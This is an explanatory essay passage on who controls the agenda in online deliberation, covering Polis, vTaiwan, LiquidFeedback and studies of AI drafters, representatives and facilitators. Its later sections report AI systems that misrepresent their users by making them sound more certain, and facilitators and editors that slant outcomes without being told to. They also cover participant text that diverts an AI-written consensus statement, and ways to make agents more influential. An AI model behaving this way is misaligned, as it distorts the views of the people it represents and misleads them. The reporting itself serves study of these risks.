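The ranking of statements also depends on how the software divides people into groups. When new votes come in, it starts from its previous grouping, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the final groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 Polis conversations. The number of groups matched what Polis had reported in only 70 of them, and most of the others had more groups after the recalculation. A statement that seems to unite two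 groups may not do so if one of them contains a faction that opposes it.

### Can duplicate accounts distort Polis?

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has described Polis as "essentially clone proof" and said that "we don't count the headcount". By Tang's account, it makes no difference whether 152 people or 15,200 hold the same view.

The published formula supports part of this claim. Suppose someone copies every account in the forum's smaller group until the group is ten times as large. Then 340 of its 480 voters agree that the tool should explain its decisions, but the group's estimate rises only from 0.70 to 0.71. In an ordinary vote, the copies would add 432 ballots. Tang has also said that participants with very similar views "share the pool of votes", which fits the formula in that each group supplies one number to be multiplied, whatever its size.

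Within a group, however, the number of voters does affect the score. Suppose 50 fake accounts vote like the smaller group on most statements, so the software places them in that group, but they agree that the tool should keep hiding posts on its own. The group's agreement with that statement rises from 9 out of 48 to 59 out of 98, and its estimate from 0.20 to 0.60. The statement's score becomes 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If the fake accounts don't vote on the other statement, that statement's score stays at 0.49, and the two swap places in the ranking.

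Fake accounts could also block agreement by forming their own group. If the software recognised 58 fake accounts as a third group, and all 58 rejected the statement about explanations, the group's estimate would be 1/60. The statement's score would fall from 0.49 to about 0.008, even though no real member had changed their mind.

Real people can have a similar effect in related systems. Community Notes, on the social network X, adds a note to a post if people who usually disagree rate the note as helpful. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that negative ratings from a small group of dissimilar users contributed to notes disappearing after X had displayed them. Community Notes uses a different formula from Polis, and the study wasn't about fake accounts, so it doesn't show how often anyone manipulates Polis.

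Creating extra Polis accounts can be easy. According to Gelauff, Polis is designed more for easy access than for reliable identification and normally recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies may be counted as several people. An account usually has to vote on at least seven statements before it affects the groups, which slows down anyone doing this by hand, but a program can do it quickly. Organisers can require participants to log in. Gelauff excluded two conversations because of doubts about the integrity of their votes, but didn't estimate how common duplicate accounts are.

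### What organisers and the software control

Gelauff also examined how organisers behaved in 119 Polis conversations, nearly all with at least 100 participants. Before voting began, organisers had typically written 23 seed statements, about 18% of the final list in the median conversation. In 61% of the conversations, they added more later. Seeds can establish what a conversation is about, but organisers don't seem to have chosen them mainly to win easy agreement. Majorities agreed with 70% of the opening seeds, compared with 84% of the statements participants wrote.

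Organisers have more control over what participants add. In about half of the conversations, nobody could see a new statement until a moderator approved it. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, participants submitted about 37,000 statements, and moderators rejected 45% of them. A few very large conversations push that figure up. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations with few statements to vote on and 30% in more open ones. Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator has accepted or rejected their statement.

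Gelauff found 1,212 statements that had received at least ten votes from other participants before a moderator rejected them. Compared with similar statements in the same conversations, they drew more passes but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly removed statements that people found unclear or irrelevant, rather than unpopular opinions. The comparison leaves out statements that a moderator rejected before anyone could vote on them, where bias would be hardest to detect.

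Organisers can't edit a statement, so to reword one they have to reject it and post a replacement. About 10% of the statements that organisers added during a conversation closely resembled one that a participant had already written, but only 0.2% resembled one that a participant wrote afterwards. Some of the 10% were probably replacements. A small change in wording can matter, as when "The tool should not hide posts" becomes "The tool should not hide posts without good reason".

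The software decides which statements each person sees. In the more open conversations, the median participant voted on only about 15% of the statements available. Polis picks the next one by a weighted lottery, in which a statement's weight is

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here N is the number of votes on the statement so far, and Polis estimates P(agree) and P(pass) from all participants together. E is larger for statements that help separate people on the map. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling towards 1 as votes come in.

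The formula favours statements that early voters liked. If the first ten people all agree with one statement, its P(agree) is 11/12. If the first ten all disagree with another, its P(agree) is 1/12. All else being equal, the first statement's weight is 11² = 121 times the second's. If "Switch the tool off" happens to reach ten supporters of the tool first, few later participants may see it, including those who would have agreed. A high value of E can partly offset this.

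Polis hasn't always followed this formula. Gelauff found that it gave every statement the same weight until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. An organiser who relied on the published description during those 16 months would have been wrong about how Polis chose which statements to show people.

### Sorting opinion on Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a public consultation process. Taiwan's government set it up with volunteer programmers after the Sunflower Movement, a protest against the way the government made decisions. In 2015, close to 2,000 people took part in a vTaiwan consultation on how the country should regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. The participants, who included taxi drivers and Uber drivers, produced nearly 200 statements.

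Small and colleagues report that participants split into groups for and against Uber, but that both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance and wanted the government to improve taxi services so that taxis and Uber offered the same quality. A fixed questionnaire about whether to allow Uber could easily have missed this agreement. The Ministry of Transportation later revised several regulations.

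In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng went through the same consultation day by day and found that the organisers and the software had more influence. The opening question was whether Uber's basic service needed to obey the same laws as taxi companies, which invited yes-or-no answers. Before the official start, a moderator posted statements on subjects such as tax and insurance. When a participant argued that Uber was an IT company, the moderator soon added the opposite view, that it belonged to the service industry.

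On the second day, several participants complained that the government was failing to enforce its own laws against Uber. The moderator deleted four of these statements, possibly because they were too long. A shorter one, probably by the moderator, called on the government to suspend Uber and said that citizens needn't give their opinions on the matter. It ended up with more negative votes than any other statement. Moats and Tseng can't say how the longer originals would have done, since hardly anyone voted on them.

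After moderation, 98 statements remained. Small and colleagues say that the others were unclear, irrelevant or repeated a view already on the list. Polis didn't yet choose statements by weight, so its developers advised moderators to keep the list short to save participants' time. That was a practical reason to remove about half of the statements, but moderators had to decide which differences in wording were worth a vote.

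The software put participants into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two by the third. Moats and Tseng found that many people in each group agreed with statements popular in the other, and that some who wanted tighter regulation also liked Uber's prices. Shortly after the number of groups fell to two, the statements became more clearly for or against Uber. Participants could see a map of the groups, which may have encouraged them to take sides, but the votes may already have been dividing that way. Moats and Tseng say they can't separate the two explanations. Their own map counts agreement but not disagreement, so it may make people look less divided than they were.

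Figures from the Polis developers give this criticism some support. The line on the map from supporters to opponents of Uber accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. Some of the rest was presumably random, but "for or against Uber" was still a very incomplete summary of what people thought.

Participants may also prefer a different kind of summary. In a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), cited by Gelauff, a nationally representative sample saw several summaries of opinion. People felt better represented by one that used a method from social choice theory than by the one from Polis.

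### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to collect rules for an AI model from about 1,000 American adults. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI, after Anthropic's practice of training its models on a written list of principles, or "constitution". Until then, Anthropic's staff had written the list.

The organisers supplied seed statements to show participants what a rule might look like. Moderators removed submissions that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or repetitive. The organisers then took the statements with enough support across the groups, merged similar ones, and reworded them in the form the training method required. Participants had voted on the original statements, but not on the merged and reworded list that Anthropic used to train the model.

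## Does AI spread control of the agenda or concentrate it?

The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI merged and reworded the participants' statements themselves. A language model could do that job for any community, which would give whoever runs the model control over the wording of every proposal. But a model could also help each member write a proposal, and many more people would then shape the agenda. Communities have begun to use AI in both ways.

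### Help with writing

The hopeful case is that AI could let people express more than most ballots do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, points out that a popular proposal can fail because its wording is slightly off, and that its supporters may wait years for another try. An AI proxy that knew a citizen's views could answer many more questions, choose among more than two options and check with the citizen when it was unsure. If everyone had equal access to one, people with little time would have a more equal say.

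According to the excerpt, this hope is realistic only if citizens trust the proxy to understand them, its builder's views don't influence its advice, and nobody can hack it. People also form their preferences partly by arguing, so those who leave the arguing to a proxy may come to believe its version of what they think.

Evidence from the petition site Change.org suggests that making writing easier may not bring in new authors. In 2023 the site added an AI tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full petition. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access 11 weeks before Australians. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They checked that petitions in all four countries had been following similar trends, then compared changes in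 the first three countries with changes in Australia. They estimated that AI wrote more than half of the petitions started by people with access to the tool.

The typical petition became about 50% longer, and independent raters found petitions better written and more persuasive. Yet petitions were no more likely to attract a comment or reach ten signatures, and the number of people writing them stayed within the range the researchers had predicted from earlier trends. Petitions also became 23% more alike in meaning.

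The tool made proposals on the site more uniform but didn't increase the number of people making them. Eleven weeks is a short time, and the tool may have removed an obstacle that stopped few people, since Change.org already let anyone write a petition. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may also feel less attached to a petition they didn't write themselves, and so promote it less.

The change in vocabulary suggests that a forum's proposals might lose detail. "Stop" and "let" had been the most common verbs in petition titles, but after the tool arrived, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent and titles became less specific. A member who wants the moderation tool to stop hiding posts about funerals could end up proposing to "establish transparent moderation standards". Another member with a different complaint might get nearly the same text, and whoever shortens the list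 of proposals would reasonably merge the two.

### Representatives that write and rank

*Habermolt*, a report from May 2026, describes a platform that goes further and lets AI representatives both write and judge the proposals. By then, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations and 159 agents. Each agent interviews its user in a chat and keeps notes that it uses for every topic. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that its notes are sufficient. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf and reads everyone else's. If it judges that an important position is missing, it can add its own candidate statement. It also ranks all the candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the agents' rankings.

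On this platform, members' agents write the candidate statements, whereas the Habermas Machine writes them all centrally. The researchers tested this design on 10 deliberations, comparing the platform's winning statements with those from nine other methods. For each agent, an AI judge read the user's profile and the agent's opinion, then chose between the statement under test and a baseline that one model had written from all the opinions in a single attempt. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the comparison counted only if it made the same choice both times. A statement's representativeness score is the share of these comparisons it won, so the baseline scores 0.50 by definition.

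| Who wrote the candidates | Score from a GPT judge | Score from a Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| Members' agents, on the live platform | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| One model, writing a single statement (the baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One model, writing 15 candidates for the agents to rank | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Members' agents, each told to start from its own user's view | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The live platform beat central drafting under both judges, though the size of its lead differed widely between them. Counting the same rankings another way gave similar scores (0.57 and 0.88), so the counting rule doesn't explain the lead.

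The instructions may explain part of the live platform's lead. Its agents had to look for common ground, while the model that wrote 15 candidates had to take a different approach in each and appeal to a different coalition. That model's low scores therefore don't show that central drafting is bad at finding agreement. The baseline model, which had to find a position that most members would endorse, is a fairer comparison, and the platform's lead over it is smaller. In the last row of the table, each agent had to build its statement around its own user's view, and the winner scored no better than the winner from the central list, so having agents write the candidates isn't enough to raise the score.

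The live platform may also have had an advantage because its statements built up over weeks, as agents read earlier ones and added others, while the rival methods produced theirs in a single run. No human member judged any of the statements, and a statement could match what an agent wrote about its user but still be wrong about the user.

The winning statements were also vague. On a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), the two judges gave the live platform's winners 2.2 and 1.5. They gave 3.9 and 2.9 to a single model that had to be specific. The researchers suggest that a designer could add a step that rewrites the platform's winner to be more specific. On the forum, this could turn a principle written by the members' agents, such as "Moderation should respect members", into a rule that someone can apply, but a central model would have written that rule.

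### Many agents with one voice

A hundred agents may contribute fewer than a hundred distinct opinions. *Habermolt* measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their stored notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after a fresh interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words.

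Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Still, two other results suggest that much of the similarity came from the models. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747), and agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points out an action by the agent that may misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but it is at least as likely that most never looked. A correction also changes only the agent's notes for future topics, not the opinions it has already given on similar ones, so it comes too late for some decisions.

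The few people who complained often wanted to soften what their agent had written. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a second consideration that the agent had left out. The platform's instructions probably encouraged these errors, because they require each agent to open with a clear claim and forbid it to use "however" or present both sides. The designers sensibly wanted to prevent bland summaries, but their instructions made every user sound more certain, including those who were undecided.

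Another instruction requires agents to rank vague statements low. Suppose the forum used the platform and 300 members wanted a cautious statement that left the details for later. Their agents would still rank it low, because of a rule that no member had voted for and few knew about.

### Agents among the members

AI agents can also join a discussion as ordinary members. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects the language a group settles on. Each group had 24 members, and the researchers varied the share of AI agents from none to three quarters. All members saw the same abstract shape, a tangram. In each of 40 rounds, software paired them at random, and both partners described the shape without being told whether the other was a person or an AI agent. They then saw each other's description and a score for how similar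 the two were. Over time, a group could converge on a shared description.

When agents made up a third of the group, the researchers credited them with 60.7% of the final words. To calculate this, the researchers took the words that appeared in all of the last five rounds, went back to the rounds in which each had first spread, and compared how often agents and people had used it then, adjusting for the number of each. After that adjustment, equal influence per head would give 50%, not 33%, so an agent had about one and a half times as much influence on the vocabulary as a person. If the split was the same for every word, the eight agents accounted for about 44% of the early uses.

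The agents had this influence because they began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. A person who met several agents would read much the same text each time, while every human partner offered something different. Groups in which one member in eight was an agent agreed more closely at the end than all-human groups, and they kept to human descriptions, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When one member in three was an agent, final agreement was 23% weaker than in all-human groups. When three in four were agents, agreement was strong again, but the descriptions now mentioned triangles and squares. People in these groups also reported agreeing less with the final description than people in groups with few agents.

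Whoever configures the agents can change these results. When the researchers told agents to keep to their own wording, the group agreed less, and the agents' influence on the ideas in the final description, relative to their influence on its words, more than doubled. A smaller version of the same model had less influence, apparently because it couldn't keep its descriptions consistent.

The experiment is some evidence that agents could influence a community's wording, but it doesn't show that they could talk the community into a policy. If agents write a third of the posts in a thread about the moderation tool, the terms members use to discuss the tool, and later the terms on the ballot, may come disproportionately from the agents. But the game scored members on matching their partner, and nobody loses anything if the group calls a shape a rabbit. A forum member who disagrees about the tool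 has reasons not to go along with others, can bring up facts and can vote no. Forum members also choose which threads to read and whom to believe, while the game paired members at random.

### Steering through instructions

An AI system can also affect a decision even when it only runs the discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three people discuss how to divide a budget among three charities, with real donations depending on the results. In the larger of their two studies, 225 groups each held three five-minute chats, one with no facilitator, one with an AI facilitator that summarised, and one with an AI facilitator that asked questions and tried to correct common failures of discussion.

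Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but allocations differed when one was present. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Nobody had instructed either facilitator to disfavour it. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated the splits members had proposed, which made unusual proposals more prominent.

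Participants preferred the chats with a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, although members contributed no more equally than in chats without one. A forum that judged its AI facilitator by a satisfaction survey would therefore probably miss this kind of steering. The researchers did not design the study to test for shifts towards particular charities, so others need to replicate the result before anyone relies on its size.

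Researchers have traced a political lean in an AI feature on the social network X to a single instruction. The feature, "Explain this post", uses the AI model Grok to write three short points of background about a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran X's published instructions five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Another AI model sorted the resulting 1,170 points by stance.

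For pro-choice posts, 35% of the points supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's stance and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The pro-life lean depended on the guideline that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, Grok's tendencies to support pro-life posts more and contradict pro-choice posts more were no longer statistically significant.

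The test covered one topic and didn't measure whether the background changed any reader's mind, but it does show that one sentence of instructions can have a large effect. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so someone who read the instructions without testing them might not have predicted the effect. The researchers could find the cause only because X had published the instructions.

Choosing such an instruction is an agenda decision because it determines, before anyone takes part, what people will see when they judge. This may be the background to a post, as on X, or the options themselves in a community that uses AI to draft them. If the forum's moderators tell a model to "propose practical improvements to the moderation tool", the model may read every complaint and write ten good proposals, none of which is to switch the tool off. If a member had written that proposal, they would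 notice a moderator deleting it. An instruction can keep the proposal from being written, and it applies to every later ballot until someone changes it.

AI models can also slant people's posts without being told to. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning, but the models still shifted the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism.

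Small shifts like these could add up if members read one another's edited posts. In a mathematical model that the researchers propose, each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). People repeatedly average their original opinion, which gets a weight of λ, with the opinions they see in others' posts. An AI editor pulls every post part of the way towards the editor's own neutral point, and the share of the distance it leaves is m. If everyone uses the editor, everyone has the same λ and influence is evenly balanced, then

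long-run shift = shift from one edit × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the forum's average opinion of the moderation tool is 0.40 and the editor's neutral point is 0.70. Each edit moves a post a tenth of the way to the neutral point, so m is 0.9 and one round of editing raises the average post by 0.03. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, and the members' average opinion ends up about 0.057 higher. In simulations on a real Twitter network, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the shift from one edit. These figures assume that people form opinions as the model describes, and nobody has measured such a shift in a real community.

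### False crowds and diverted drafts

People outside a community can use AI to influence its agenda too. In many countries, citizens can put a law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that the need for legal expertise used to limit these citizens' initiatives, since a draft had to survive review by the courts. A language model can now write a competent draft for one motivated person with a subscription, which spreads control of the agenda, at least in theory.

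An initiative still needs signatures, and Altman expects AI to help organised interests most in gathering them. Software can pick out the people easiest to persuade and send volunteers to their doors. It can also invent thousands of supporters online, so that real people join what looks like a popular movement. Unions and community groups, which have to hold meetings and build agreement, would struggle to keep up. Altman illustrates the danger with an imaginary European country in 2029, where an AI-run campaign drafts an initiative for mass deportations and wins with 58% of the vote.

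That story is fiction, and the article doesn't measure how many initiatives AI has produced. The Change.org results give reason to doubt that easier drafting will by itself cause a flood of proposals. They don't count against the other half of the argument, because the study covered ordinary petition writers, not campaigns that faked support. When everyone can draft, the advantage goes to those who can afford the rest of a campaign. If the forum required 20 signatures for a proposal about the tool, someone with 20 convincing fake accounts could get one onto the ballot whenever they liked, while a real member would have to find 19 others who agreed.

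An AI system that drafts the options from members' comments can also be manipulated. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) found that text from participants can divert an AI-written consensus statement, most easily when opinion is evenly split. In tests on one small model, layered defences cut the share of diverted statements from 57.9% to 20.2%. A slanted draft is also most likely to change the result of a vote when opinion is evenly split.

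### Who wrote the options for the agents

Some researchers want AI representatives to give the public a say over AI itself. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested this idea with 746 Americans and three procedures. In one, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In another, participants themselves joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

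Participants gave average ratings of 7.6 out of 10 for speaking for themselves, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single model. On these ratings, agents closed only a little over half of the gap between the single model and direct participation. They closed 68% of the gap on a separate satisfaction questionnaire and 82% for the fairness of the procedure. No participant talked with other people, so the study can't show how agents compare with an ordinary human discussion.

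The researchers, rather than the participants, chose the six topics and the four priorities for each. For each topic, the participants discussed how to divide a budget among the four priorities. For AI and the economy, these were growth, laws to protect human work, higher taxes on AI companies, and a basic income. A participant who wanted to slow the development of AI could not assign money to that. An AI model called the Policy Writer then turned each discussion into a budget.

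The researchers fixed the list of priorities, and worded them to divide opinion about evenly, because of the results of an earlier experiment. In that experiment, agents wrote rules for governing groups of AI agents, on behalf of simulated people. The agents agreed as soon as the procedure allowed in all 1,000 discussions. By an AI model's count, 916 of the resulting policies required human approval for some actions. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own group's policies, but also in 69% of the policies of groups they had no part in.

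That looks like success if nearly everyone wants the same rules, but one model may also have written much the same thing for different people, as seems to have happened on Habermolt. The fixed budget produced measurable disagreement, but only about the options the researchers had supplied.

Even with a fixed list, some agents got results closer to their preferences than others did. The researchers ran about 6,000 further discussions between agents representing simulated people and randomly varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Influence also depended on the model, with Claude Opus 5 ahead of four rivals and Mistral Large behind them.

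A repeat of the experiment with five Gemini models shows the size of these effects. On average, the final budget overlapped by 75.0% with what an agent's simulated person wanted, compared with 68.8% for the budgets of groups that person wasn't in. Having an agent in the discussion thus raised the overlap by about 6.2 percentage points. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent that wrote 100 words instead of 5 gained about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of being represented. Members who knew this could tell their agents to be long-winded and stubborn, and those who kept the default settings would lose influence without noticing. The advantage would presumably shrink if everyone gave their agents these instructions.

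### When each answer holds

AI is most likely to spread control of the agenda where difficulty with writing keeps people from making proposals. A member who writes poorly in the forum's language, or who can't turn a complaint into a rule, gains a great deal from a model that drafts the rule. The gain lasts only if the member reads the draft and can put it on the ballot as it stands. Agents can extend this benefit to absent members if they first ask those members about the topic and don't all rely on the same model's assumptions. Habermolt's interviews seem to help with this, but most of its opinions came from stored notes rather than interviews.

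Control is likely to become more concentrated where members can't see or change the instructions, where one model writes for everybody, or where someone else has fixed the list of options. This can happen without the people in charge intending it. Nobody meant to take money from the Global Fund for Women, and Habermolt's designers were trying to make opinions more distinct.

AI can spread control over drafting proposals while concentrating control over which ones reach the ballot. When the forum had 40 proposals and room for four on the ballot, one in ten got through. If each of its 1,000 members had an agent that wrote a proposal, only one in 250 would. Few members would read 1,000 proposals, so they would have to rely on software to choose. Whoever controls the shortlist therefore gains influence as AI helps more people propose. If the same model drafts the proposals and makes the shortlist,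 its omissions at one stage may go uncorrected at the other. The risk is greater on a question such as whether to switch off an AI tool, if the tool's supplier also supplies the model that picks the options.

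## Procedures that resist a biased agenda

Most forms of agenda power have a direct remedy. For example, if the moderators write the only proposal, the forum can let any member put a rival proposal on the same ballot. The table lists a remedy for each power.

| What the agenda setter does | Remedy | Support for the remedy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an issue off the ballot | A set number of members can force a vote | Use in a German party and a Belgian region | Issues that nobody dares to raise |
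| Makes a single offer | Rival proposals on the same ballot | Theory | Whether anyone writes a rival |
| Relies on a bad default | An explicit default and a "none of these" option | Theory, and school budgets in Oregon | Who writes the default |
| Chooses the order of votes | Members rank all the options at once | Proof | Options missing from the list |
| Splits a majority among similar options | A counting rule that near-duplicates can't upset | Proof | Similar options that members don't rank together |
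| Lists a favoured option first | A separate random order for each member | Elections in California that order candidates by lottery | Slanted wording |
| Votes early and visibly | Sealed votes until the close | A randomised trial with online ratings | Open campaigning by the author |
| Picks the deadline or adds rounds | Dates and rounds fixed before proposals arrive | Theory | Real emergencies |
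| Chooses between premises and conclusion | An announcement, before anyone votes, of which answers count | Theory | Either choice can favour one side |

### Designing the ballot

In the earlier example, a rival proposal of 50%, the median member's favourite, would beat both the default of 20% and the moderators' offer of 80%. If nobody has written one, a "none of these" option can help, but only if it means something other than keeping the default.

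Rejecting a proposal could reopen the question to all proposers instead of keeping the present rule. Suppose members expect a second round to end at 50%. If the median member dislikes another round as much as being ten points from their favourite, they will accept nothing above 60%. The ballot should therefore list "keep the present rule" and "none of these, reopen the question" as separate options. Reopening achieves little if only the moderators can propose in the next round, since they can offer 80% again.

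Once several proposals are on the ballot, ranking them all at once takes away the moderators' power over the order of votes, but moderators could still split a majority by adding similar options. In 1987 the American economist Nicolaus Tideman defined a property of voting rules that prevents this, called independence of clones. Options in a group are clones if no voter ranks an outside option between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether an option outside the group wins. Instant runoff has this property, unlike plurality voting and the Borda count, but it can eliminate a Condorcet winner, as it did with Flag.

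Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, passes except in some ties, and it always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. It goes through the pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the earlier example with nine members, Appeal beat Spam 7–2, Review beat Appeal 6–3 and Spam beat Review 5–4. The rule accepts the first two results and skips the third, so Review wins, as it did under the Schulze method.

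Ranked pairs' guarantee against clones covers only options that every voter ranks together. If 40 members rank Hide between a 12-hour and a 24-hour version of Flag, the two versions aren't clones. Ten copies of one proposal can't change the winner, but they use up attention and may stop people from reading the eleventh option.

When all members see the same random order, one option still comes first for everyone, though by chance. If each of 1,000 members gets a separate random order, each of ten options comes first on about 100 ballots. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026), a survey of eight platforms, reports that Go Vocal shows everyone the same random order and changes it once a day, while Parta changes the order each time someone opens the list.

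Keeping all votes sealed until the poll closes, including the author's own, makes herding and strategic voting harder. The developers of LiquidFeedback, a voting platform from Berlin, warn in *The Liquid Democracy Journal* (2017) that publishing ranked ballots before a poll closes encourages tactical voting.

The forum should also fix the number of rounds in advance, since an agenda setter can gain from adding rounds or inventing a deadline. Ali and colleagues found that a setter who can adapt gets the same result under several common voting procedures, so changing the procedure isn't enough. Putting all the options on a single ballot removes the chance to adapt, but it would bring back the take-it-or-leave-it offer if only one person could make proposals. A single round therefore works only if members can add competing options.

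### Thresholds and queues in LiquidFeedback

An open invitation to propose can produce far more text than anyone will read. Janssens and Van De Putte counted proposals in 19 public consultations and found a median of 628 and a range of 83 to 18,859. Most people look only at the top of a long list, so its order matters. Listing the newest first rewards people who repost the same idea, while listing the most popular first helps proposals that early visitors happened to like. A random order is fairer, but members lose a way to promote good proposals. Janssens and Van De Putte note that nobody has run systematic experiments on how these methods affect deliberation.

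LiquidFeedback's developers wanted a process that needed no moderator with special powers. *The evolution of proportional representation in LiquidFeedback* (Behrens, 2014) explains that any member can post an initiative or a rival to an existing one, and that the software groups rivals into an issue. At least one initiative must gain enough supporters within, say, four weeks for the issue to go forward. After eight weeks of discussion and four of verification, each initiative needs enough supporters to reach the ballot, and voting takes another four weeks. An initiative's author can't shorten or extend these phases.

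The first versions ranked rival initiatives by number of supporters. Behrens shows how a "noisy minority" could exploit this. If 41% of members support 100 near-copies of one idea, a proposal with 38% support can rank 102nd. The paper *Proportional Rankings* (2016) gives a similar case in which half of a population approves none of the first 100 options.

In March 2013, LiquidFeedback introduced a queue that gives groups places in proportion to their size. The software fills the queue from the bottom. It divides each member's one unit of weight equally among the proposals they support that don't yet have a place. It then gives the lowest free place to the proposal with the least weight and recalculates the weights.

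Suppose 490 forum members support four versions of Hide, 300 support two versions of Flag and 210 support Off.

| Place | Weight of each Hide | Weight of each Flag | Weight of Off | Proposal placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 122.5 | 150 | 210 | Hide |
| 6th | 163.3 | 150 | 210 | Flag |
| 5th | 163.3 | 300 | 210 | Hide |
| 4th | 245 | 300 | 210 | Off |
| 3rd | 245 | 300 | – | Hide |
| 2nd | 490 | 300 | – | Flag |
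| 1st | 490 | – | – | Hide |

If the ballot has four places, it will include two versions of Hide, one of Flag, and Off. Choosing proposals by their number of supporters would have filled all four places with versions of Hide. In general, if P people each support at least one proposal, any group of more than P/(N + 1) people who all support the same set of proposals gets one of them into the first N places. Here that means more than 200 people.

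*Dynamic Proportional Rankings* (2021) describes another method, in which members earn credit over time and the supporters of a proposal spend theirs to give it the next place as soon as they have enough between them. If everyone earns credit at the same rate, this method produces the same order in the example.

Members can exploit the queue by hiding some of their support. Someone who supports both Off and a popular compromise gives Off only half a unit of weight. If the compromise seems certain of a place, they can help Off by not supporting the compromise. If many people do this, the compromise may lose its place. Behrens acknowledges the problem of hidden support and says no proportional method avoids it completely.

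The largest test of LiquidFeedback was in Germany's Pirate Party, which had 13,836 registered users on the platform. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013. Members cast about 499,000 votes on 6,517 initiatives in 3,565 issues. That is an average of about 1.8 initiatives per issue, so at least one issue in six had only one proposal, although anyone could have posted a rival.

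Regular voters approved about 71% of initiatives on average. Kling and colleagues suggest that the support threshold had already removed many weak ones, much as earlier discussion may do in DAOs. Members grew more critical with experience, and approval among the votes they cast themselves fell from about 80% to below 50%.

Power also built up through delegation, which the designers had not restricted. Members could delegate their votes to others, and a few "super-voters" collected more than 100 delegations each. Kling and colleagues found that super-voters often sided with the majority and didn't fully use their power to change results. Even so, many users became inactive after a dispute over whether the system was democratic. Little can be learned about the proportional queue from the records, which end only eight months after the software introduced it.

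A fixed threshold also lets any group large enough to pass it flood the ballot. For version 4, Behrens, Nitsche and Swierczek designed a threshold that rises by a constant factor with each open issue. Suppose an issue needs 50 supporters when none are open, and that number doubles for every ten open issues. A determined group of 250 could get 24 issues through, after which any new issue, from anyone, would need 264 supporters until some closed. The developers concede that groups can abuse the rule in this way to shut out minorities, but think its advantages are greater.

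### Agenda panels chosen by lot

A community can have a few randomly chosen members set the agenda instead of counting supporters. Kapelner argues in *Reviving the Boule* that this avoids the common objection that random assemblies take decisions away from everyone else. In ancient Athens, a randomly selected council called the boule prepared the agenda, and the citizens' assembly made the decisions.

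In *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, Bouricius (2013) proposes dividing lawmaking among separate bodies. An Agenda Council chosen by lottery picks topics but can't write or vote on laws, so the people who set the agenda don't decide the outcome. Panels of about a dozen volunteers write drafts, and a randomly selected Review Panel of perhaps 150 people combines and amends them. A Policy Jury of at least 400 then hears arguments for and against the final bill and votes by secret ballot without discussing it. Bouricius rules out discussion among jurors to avoid groupthink and polarisation, but this also prevents them from correcting one another's mistakes.

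Any citizen can also use a petition to force a topic onto the agenda. Bouricius has a separate Rules Council set the number of signatures, since an Agenda Council might protect its own power by demanding too many. The design as a whole is a proposal, so its effects are unknown.

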